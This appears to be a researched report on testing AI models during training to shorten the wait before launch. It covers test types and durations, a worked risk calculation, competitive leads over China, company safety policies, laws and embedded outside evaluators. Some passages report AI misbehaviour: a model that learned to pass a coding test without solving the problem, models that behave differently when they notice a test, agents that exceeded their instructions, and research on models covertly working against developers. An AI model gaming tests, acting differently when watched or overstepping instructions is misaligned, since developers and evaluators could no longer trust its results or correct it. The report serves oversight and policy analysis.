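# Testing AI models during training to shorten the wait before launch

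## How a model is trained, tested and launched

Before AI developers launch a major new language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it follows its instructions. Thorough testing can take weeks. If it begins only after training ends, the finished model sits unused in the meantime, so some developers start testing unfinished versions during training. But an unfinished version differs from the model the public will get, and the last rounds of training can change the abilities or behavior that a test measured.

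### From pretraining to launch

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. For example, it may respond to a request by writing another similar one, as though continuing a list.

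Post-training covers everything after that. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to a high score. This stage shapes both the model's skills and its conduct. In its release document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, and that this reasoning also helps them follow safety rules.

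At any step of either stage, the developer can save a copy of the weights. This copy is a checkpoint, or snapshot. Engineers can load it onto other machines and send it questions just as they would with a finished model, while the training run carries on from the same point. Testing alongside training is possible for this reason. Very early checkpoints are a partial exception, since a model fresh from pretraining may not follow instructions well enough to attempt a test, and needs some fine-tuning first. The earliest of the six snapshots in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* had had only a minimal amount. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results.)

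During training, developers often make a helpful-only version of the model, which answers without refusing, alongside the version meant for customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards. Customers never see this version. Testers use it to measure what the model knows, because they learn little about that when a model declines to answer a question about pathogens.

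Towards the end of post-training, the developer picks one or more release candidates, which are late checkpoints that it may launch if they pass testing. There may be several in a row, with more training in between. The last of them, the exact set of weights that is launched, is the final model. Developers keep updating models after launch, however, so the final model may not be the last version. OpenAI, for example, warns that scores for the latest versions of its earlier models may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

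Launch usually means release to the public, but a company's staff may start using a model earlier, for instance to write code for the next one. Some developers now also wait before this internal use. In late 2026 Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

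### The kinds of test and how long they take

The quickest tests are automated. A script gives the model hundreds of questions or tasks, and another program marks the answers. This program is often a second language model that follows a marking scheme written by experts. Some tasks are long, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Success is easy to score because the model has to find that text.

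In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous output from the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this differs from automated testing because the expert can change approach after seeing the model's answers. The method examines the model's behavior in depth but covers only a narrow range of it.

In a human uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help, another group attempts it with ordinary tools such as internet search, and researchers compare the results. In the trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants who used the model scored 50% on average, and those who didn't scored 24%. Every plan in both groups contained errors that would have made it fail.

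For durations, the best single source is the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, sorts tests into three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks once staff have checked the results and written them up.
- Tests with some manual work, such as prompting tailored to the model and a limited amount of red-teaming, take one to two weeks.
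- Full expert red-teaming, which may come with an uplift trial, can take several weeks.

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. A model that went through all three in sequence would spend about five weeks or more in testing, if "several" means at least three. These figures are rough, because the institute called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and models have changed a great deal since.

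The time people spend with a model is only part of the total time a test takes. Deloitte's experts probed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for three days, and the uplift trial took two, but somebody also had to recruit the participants, design the task and mark the plans. Some of this work, though not the marking, can happen before any checkpoint exists.

Outside testers run tests of all these kinds, but they are often limited by how long the developer gives them access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so the list is only a guide to the range. The periods for recent models run from three working days, for the AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.6, to about three weeks, for the research organisation METR with GPT-5. The list also quotes the European Union's code of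 practice for general-purpose AI, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most methods. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that caps how much they can run.

A much longer arrangement began in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, is to have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to training checkpoints. The team will have time to study how a model comes to be the way it is, which is impossible in three days.

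### Which tests a developer can repeat

Once someone has built an automated test, running it on the next checkpoint takes computing power and a little staff time, so developers can repeat it throughout training. Google's guidance on safety testing distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. The team building the model runs "development evaluations" throughout training to see how far the model is from its launch criteria. A separate group runs "assurance evaluations" at milestones and passes back only general findings, which helps keep the test questions out of training. If the questions leak, the model may learn the test, and its score then measures little else. Frequent testing makes such leaks more likely unless someone guards against them.

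Axios reports that the harder cybersecurity tests now use so much computing power that some are becoming unaffordable. An automated score is also weak evidence that a model cannot do something. In a good capability evaluation (a test of the most a model can do), testers search for the prompts, tools and settings that produce its best performance, and they have to repeat some of that search for each model. The AI Security Institute has low confidence that its quick tier of tests reveals the most a model can do, and it advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

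Red-teaming and uplift trials are harder to repeat. Experts are scarce, and a volunteer who has spent two days on a task is no longer a novice at it, so each new trial needs new volunteers. Developers tend to do this work once, on whichever checkpoint is available, or to leave it out. Anthropic, for example, says in the Opus 5 card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the result would be unlikely to change its assessment.

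When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed after the one trial, Anthropic did not repeat the trial on the final model. Instead, it ran the automated tests on that model and checked that the scores fell within the range of those from the earlier snapshot. This is a confirmation test, a short set of tests on the final model meant to show that earlier results still hold. It sensibly saves effort, but it assumes that two versions with similar automated test results would also perform similarly when used by a person planning an attack. The AI Security Institute lists almost the same assumption among its open scientific questions: how far results from a quick tier of tests can stand in for those from a slower one, and where they no longer can.

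### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Whether an early test result still holds at launch depends largely on whether the test measured capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Capabilities are what the model can do. Behaviour is what it tends to do, such as refuse, deceive or overstep its instructions. Safeguards are the protections the developer puts around it, such as filters that block dangerous questions and rules about who may have access. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short of the skill required, while the fully trained version refused. The refusal showed how the model behaved, but a tester who saw only that result would not know whether the model was capable of running the campaign.

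Developers have not always published results for both the protected model and a version that seldom refuses requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 gave results only for the model with its protections on, while Anthropic reported the capabilities of Claude 3 and 3.5 only from versions that seldom refused.

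A model gets much of its capability from pretraining, but post-training can still raise it, and developers use reinforcement learning on hard problems partly for that purpose. The change may be uneven across skills. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or independent work. Capability can also grow after training ends, for example when a developer connects the model to web search or an outsider finds a better way to prompt it. The helpful-only version has a different last stretch of training from the final model, so using its score to judge the final model's capability requires an inference from one set of weights to another, even if the test is perfectly timed.

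Behaviour is more exposed to late changes, because post-training shapes it right up to the last step. Anthropic found that reinforcement learning had led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write code that passed a particular test without solving the problem, and partly corrected this habit before launch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks automatic warnings of misconduct from one step of reinforcement learning to the next, to spot new bad habits and the return of old ones. Behaviour can also change without further training. Recent Claude models handled harmful requests better when Anthropic added its standard safety instructions to the start of a conversation.

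Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make behaviour tests underestimate or overestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use. A model may behave better when it notices a test, but in one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. A later checkpoint may also be better than an earlier one at noticing that it is being tested.

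Safeguards are largely separate from the model's weights, and the developer can change them at any time, including after launch. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights under two names. Fable, for the general public, has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, has looser filters. If the developer changes a filter, it has to test that filter again, but capability results from the model without filters remain valid. More reinforcement learning could invalidate all of these results, including those for the filters, which would have to handle the new weights' outputs.

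### Testing after training and testing alongside it

In the simpler order of work, the developer finishes training, freezes the model, tests it and then launches. Every test is run on the final model or something very close to it, but a week's delay in testing delays the launch by a week. If the tests reveal a fault that only more training can fix, the weights change and the developer has to repeat some of the testing.

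In the other order, the developer tests checkpoints while post-training continues, running the slow tests early and a confirmation test at the end. The drawback is that the earlier tests do not cover late changes, meaning anything the developer does to the model after the checkpoint on which a test ran. Late changes also matter to a proposal for compulsory waiting periods. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that the waiting period could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company ends up using. Early testing cannot shorten the wait below the fixed minimum if the period starts at the final checkpoint. Starting it at a similar checkpoint would require someone to define what counts as similar.

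Saving time is only one reason to test early. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies' policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after launch, and some evaluators consider the tests during training more urgent. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal testing, well before any customer saw it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Such a requirement works against saving time, because making training wait for a check also delays launch.

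Weeks matter in arguments about national competition because the leads are short. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. Anyone who believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first can see each week of testing as a week off that lead. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as holding that belief, but he still wants the industry to slow down.

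The case for testing during training therefore depends on how many days it takes off the wait before launch and how often a late change means an early result is no longer true.

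## How much waiting time early testing can save

A small calculation illustrates how the time a developer saves by testing early relates to the risk it takes. The two durations are close to published figures, but the three probabilities are guesses.

### A worked example

Suppose the full set of tests, from automated ones to expert red-teaming and an uplift trial, takes F weeks. A developer that starts testing when training ends must wait F weeks to launch. If it instead runs the full set on a late checkpoint while training continues, it only needs a c-week confirmation test after training ends. If that test shows a change, the developer repeats the full set on the final model and waits another F weeks.

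The rest depends on three probabilities:

- v is the chance that late changes alter an answer that matters, such as whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen.
- s is the chance that the confirmation test detects such a change when there is one. This is the test's sensitivity.
- f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the chance that the confirmation test signals a change when no important answer has changed.

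The developer repeats the full tests either because the confirmation test detects a real change, which has probability v × s, or because of a false alarm, which has probability (1 − v) × f. The average wait is therefore:

expected wait = c + F × [v × s + (1 − v) × f]

The dangerous case is a change that matters and that the confirmation test misses. The developer then launches on the strength of a result that is no longer true:

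chance of launching on a wrong result = v × (1 − s)

The AI Security Institute's three tiers of testing would take at least about five weeks in sequence, so let F be six weeks. Its automated tier takes roughly one week, so let c be one week. For the guesses, take v = 0.25, s = 0.6 and f = 0.05. The confirmation test then detects a real change before 15% of launches and gives a false alarm before just under 4%, so the developer repeats the full tests about 19% of the time. The average wait is about 2.1 weeks instead of six, and the chance of launching on a wrong result is 10%.

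If s rises to 0.9, the average wait grows by about three days, to about 2.6 weeks, and the chance of a wrong result falls to 2.5%, a quarter of its earlier value. The table also includes two cases in which late changes matter half the time.

| Chance that late changes matter (v) | Sensitivity of the confirmation test (s) | Chance of repeating the full tests | Average wait | Chance of launching on a wrong result |
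|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 19% | 2.1 weeks | 10% |
| 25% | 90% | 26% | 2.6 weeks | 2.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 33% | 3.0 weeks | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 48% | 3.9 weeks | 5% |

With these durations, early testing shortens the average wait unless the developer has to repeat the full tests for more than five launches in six. Safety depends much more than the wait does on how sensitive the confirmation test is. A confirmation test that never flagged anything would give the shortest wait, one week, but also a 25% chance of launching on a wrong result. A developer that considered only the wait would therefore have a reason to prefer a poor test.

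The waits also vary widely around the average. In the first case in the table, the developer waits one week about four times in five and seven weeks the rest of the time. The seven-week wait is longer than if it had left all the testing to the end. A developer that has planned its launch around a one-week wait may be tempted to explain away a worrying difference in the scores.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

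The calculation assumes that a full rerun catches every important change. If the full tests missed one in five, the chance of launching on a wrong result with the better confirmation test (s = 0.9) would rise from 2.5% to 7%. A developer that left all its testing to the end would miss some of these changes too, and would have a 5% chance of launching on a wrong result. Early testing would therefore still be slightly riskier.

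It also assumes that a more sensitive confirmation test takes no longer. I doubt this is generally true, because the changes that automated tests miss may be the ones that only experts or volunteers can find. If the confirmation test took three weeks to reach a sensitivity of 0.9, the average wait would be about 4.6 weeks and most of the saving would be gone.

The early tests also have to finish by the time training does. The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns* reports that Meta finished pretraining a model code-named Avocado at the end of 2025, began post-training in January and aimed to release it in mid-March. That left about ten weeks for post-training and everything after it, so six weeks of tests would have had to start within the first four. A checkpoint from that early still has a lot of training ahead of it, so an important answer is more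 likely to change. Developers have some control over v, because they can lower it by waiting for a later checkpoint, but then some of the tests will still be running when training ends.

A rerun may take less than F weeks if the confirmation test shows a change in only one area, such as cybersecurity, and the developer repeats only the tests for that area. The rerun may also lead to a much longer delay if it reveals a danger that only more training can fix.

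Shorter testing brings the launch forward only if testing is on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay delays the launch. If a company needs six weeks after training to build its filters and prepare its servers for customers, it can test the model during those weeks without delaying the launch. Faster safety testing would not have helped Avocado launch sooner, because it slipped from March to at least May after doing worse than rival models at reasoning, coding and writing, according to people who spoke to the newspaper.

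The formula leaves out what may be the largest benefit of early testing, which is that developers can fix a fault during training instead of having to restart it. It also leaves out the drawbacks. Running the full set of tests on six checkpoints takes about six times as much computing power as running it on one, and the staff who check the results could be doing other work. A bad early result can also move the delay into training instead of removing it. For example, Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026 after its agents had exceeded their instructions.

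### How the weeks compare with developers' leads

In the worked example, early testing saves a little under four weeks per launch with the weaker confirmation test and about three and a half with the stronger one. The value of that time depends on how far ahead the developer is.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. In May 2026 it used this score to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. Since January, the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This standard is lenient, because the open model only had to score higher in 5% of statistical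 resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

This lag is the time before a model with roughly the same general ability becomes available for anyone to download. It is not the gap between two American companies, or strictly the gap between the United States and China, since some Chinese models are closed. Epoch thinks the lag may understate the true distance, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, it also cautions that some private testers may run open models through outside hosting services that degrade them, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

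The best figures for a specific danger are on cyberattacks. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The institute also tested the models on practice networks, including one with a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap has narrowed since 2025, when the institute found lags of six to 10 months.

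Defenders can use these lags to estimate how long they have before similar attack skills are available without a developer's protections. The lags don't cover biology, persuasion or general research ability, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. The practice networks also had no defenders fighting back. The result does not show whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

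Six weeks of testing would use about a third of a four-month lead and a fifth of a seven-month one. An average wait of 2.1 weeks would use about 12% of the shorter lead and 7% of the longer one. On these figures, early testing makes a noticeable difference, but even the slower approach uses only part of the lead.

The comparison probably overstates how much of the leading companies' lead testing takes up. Epoch dates models by their public release, so the lags it finds are what remains after those companies have done their current testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's separate estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. It adds two months because American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese ones seem to rush theirs out. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap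 With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, similarly thinks the gap may be widening out of sight because American companies have many unreleased models.

A delayed launch also doesn't necessarily slow development. If engineers work on the next model while testers examine the current one, a six-week wait delays every release by six weeks, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. It could grow if the company needs the current model to help build its successor and cannot use it until testing ends. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for research is this kind of delay, so early testing may matter more for that wait than for the public launch.

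### The dispute over what testing costs

In June 2026 David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and so "every month counts". He was arguing against a regulator that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

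The same worry had already affected policy. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May President Trump put off signing an order that would let companies volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying that it might get in the way of America's lead. The version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If each day of waiting shortens the lead by a day, 90 days would use up half of a six-month lead, and 30 days a sixth.

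The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the cost is far smaller. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would have to spend $25 million to do the same work. Training a model such as GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden lay in complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% as an overall figure. He allows another 1% for future rules. America would then be able to train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times.

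Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% cost equals only about three to six days. This seems inconsistent with a six-week wait, because his 2% figure is meant to include delay. Perhaps most development continues while the testers work. If not, a percentage of the training budget is the wrong unit for measuring what is mainly a delay.

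Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that companies can't treat testing as a separate expense, because people have to coordinate with the testers, which slows down everyone's work. The essay compares testing to Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, in the author's view, holds the business back by much more than 2.5%. The essay argues that if AI systems begin to improve themselves and the race is close, safety rules that meaningfully slowed American companies would be disastrous, but a small overhead would not matter. It does not estimate the slowdown in weeks, and it accepts that a country with a lasting tenfold advantage in computing power might be able to absorb a six-month delay.

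I think this objection applies to early testing at least as much as to testing at the end. A developer that tests every few weeks during training has a shorter wait before launch, but its engineers have to prepare checkpoints, answer testers' questions and respond to results while trying to finish the model. The worked example does not include this work.

ChinaTalk goes further than Alexander and argues that holding models back for longer might not reduce America's real lead. Chinese developers learn from American models after release, partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's advantage in computing power should be worth a lead of about 13 months and that distillation erases about half of that lead. If American companies kept each model to themselves for six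 more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from it. The few weeks that early testing saves would then add little to America's lead over Chinese rivals.

The argument is weaker if Chinese developers can no longer learn much from released models. Anthropic says its new protections may have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the cut lasts, a late American release will set Chinese developers back less.

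Other factors can change the lead by much more than a few weeks of testing can. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the crackdown on distillation could widen the overall gap to about nine months.

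However, a larger lead may not settle the dispute. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead America would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and without one, a wait of any number of weeks can seem too long.

A company's nearest rival is often another American developer, and none of these lags measures the gap between the two. Amodei's estimate of "a few months" suggests that six weeks could be a large part of that gap. As far as outsiders can tell, American rivals also depend less on copying one another's released models, so a company that waits alone has less reason to expect its competitors to slow down too. A rule that made them all wait would remove most of this disadvantage, but a company that had already done its slow tests during training would still launch first if the rule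 counted those results.

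## What company policies and laws say about when to test

A developer that tests early needs to know which events require it to test during training, whether it must test the exact weights it launches, and when it may reuse an earlier result. Most company policies and laws have some provision on what triggers testing, and several let developers reuse results. None of the main ones clearly requires a developer to repeat its full tests on the final model.

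### Triggers based on computing power and time

The first safety policies, from 2023 and 2024, tied testing to effective compute. This is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by any improvement in how efficiently the developer uses it. If a developer doubles the computing power and also uses it twice as efficiently, effective compute rises fourfold. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, because it depends on the developer's estimate of its own efficiency gains.

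Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits, because post-training can make a model more capable with little extra computing power. The table's last column shows how often each compute trigger would have required tests if effective compute grew ninefold a year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses that rate as an illustration, combining a threefold rise in computing power with a threefold gain in efficiency.

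| Policy | Rise in effective compute that triggers tests | Time limit | Interval at ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | None | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | About 8 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months | About 10 months |

At that rate, the time limit would have required tests well before the compute trigger did. If progress were twice as fast, the time between compute triggers would halve, but the time limits would stay the same.

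Anthropic originally paired its fourfold trigger with a sixfold safety margin. Its tests were meant to warn while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level, so that testing at every fourfold rise would be frequent enough. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict one with confidence. Early testing is also affected by this problem. A result far below the danger level still holds after a small late gain in capability, but a developer that cannot measure the margin doesn't know how large a gain would invalidate the result.

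The October 2024 revision also extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. A model that had reached neither trigger needed no new full assessment, so Anthropic could in principle launch one with almost four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully tested.

Readers disagreed about what the new interval meant. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and should have promised a full assessment at least every six months. Someone replying on Anthropic's side thought the policy already promised this.

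### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic dropped both triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models in internal use if Anthropic decides they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports.

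These reports come out on a schedule rather than with each model launch. If they came out six months apart, a model launched the day after one report's coverage date might not be covered until the next report, about seven months later. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it launches a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff can start using the model before the analysis appears.

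The policy does not specify which checkpoint to test, and it does not require a confirmation test. It calls for test results on each model in a report, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification". The policy sets no numerical standard for similarity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is a reason for caution about grouping models this way.

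Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a bad test result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Keeping that commitment required tests during training, because a test after training could have come too late. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic may still choose to pause in other cases.

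### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The revision no longer uses a doubling of effective compute as a trigger for testing. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A trigger based only on computing power could miss these improvements, so OpenAI planned to rely more on automated tests it can run often.

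OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, so it has to test models before they are finished.

OpenAI had to apply this requirement in August 2026. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests.

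Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, out of date for systems that can hack on their own. The announcement shifted attention from launch to the training run. Protections during training reduce the harm an unfinished model can do, but they do not show whether its test results will hold for the final version.

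The April 2025 framework is fairly permissive about reusing results. A new or updated deployment needs an assessment if it could plausibly reach a capability level that OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. An incremental update can therefore rely on earlier results unless its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. The capability tests should approximate what an attacker could get from the model OpenAI intends to deploy, but the company may run them on a helpful-only version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

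Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved in a similar direction. Its first version, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions replaced these numbers with regular "early warning" tests. The company sets an alert threshold far enough below each dangerous capability level that a model should not reach that level before the next test. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external launch, and later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or if the company judges that they perform materially better.

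### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way.

The code's safety and security chapter is the most detailed of these texts on timing. Signatories must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves. They can base these points on, for example, time, training compute or stages of development. They must also complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the European market, and explain it in a model report to the EU's AI Office.

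The full assessment does not have to repeat parts of an earlier one that are still appropriate. The chapter therefore allows a developer to run the slow tests on a checkpoint and use the results at launch, provided it can justify the claim that they still apply. If a developer deliberately changes a launched model in a way that seriously undermines the report's case for safety, it must finish an updated assessment before releasing the change.

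The code also has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has usually been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must not introduce materially different risk scenarios, and its scores on light benchmarks for each risk must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or protections that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk. A model that qualifies does not need the independent outside evaluation that the code normally expects.

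This resembles a confirmation test, although the provision seems to compare whole models rather than two checkpoints of the same model. It relies partly on quick tests in place of slow ones, so it has the weakness that the AI Security Institute identified. The condition about known differences makes it stricter than comparing scores alone. For example, a developer that had added a lot of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would struggle to claim that it could foresee no increase in risk.

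California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report, including summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it launches a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no test trigger based on compute or time and does not specify which version to test. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

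SB 53 turns some promises into legal duties, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. It therefore matters which document contains a promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. It says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commitment on test timing may therefore be harder to enforce if it appears only in a voluntary policy.

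New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach. It requires published frameworks and reports but doesn't specify which checkpoint to test.

None of these laws sets a fixed number of days between the end of training and launch. A developer can therefore legally shorten the wait by testing early, as long as it completes the required assessments and reports on time.

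### Outside evaluators inside the companies

External tests often took place on the final checkpoint shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo thinks this is too late and too narrow, partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, an outsider who receives only the finished model cannot check whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

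In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit "embedded" evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) interprets the commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. On that reading, evaluators should be able to see checkpoints while training continues.

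Anthropic started first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Those systems probably include model checkpoints, since Anthropic tests them during training. The METR team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

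METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR may question these publicly, but without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four outside organisations. Its terms are more explicit about checkpoints. A passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data among the resources that assessors can receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. The four have different jobs:

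- Apollo Research, whose access includes training checkpoints, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and correct faults.
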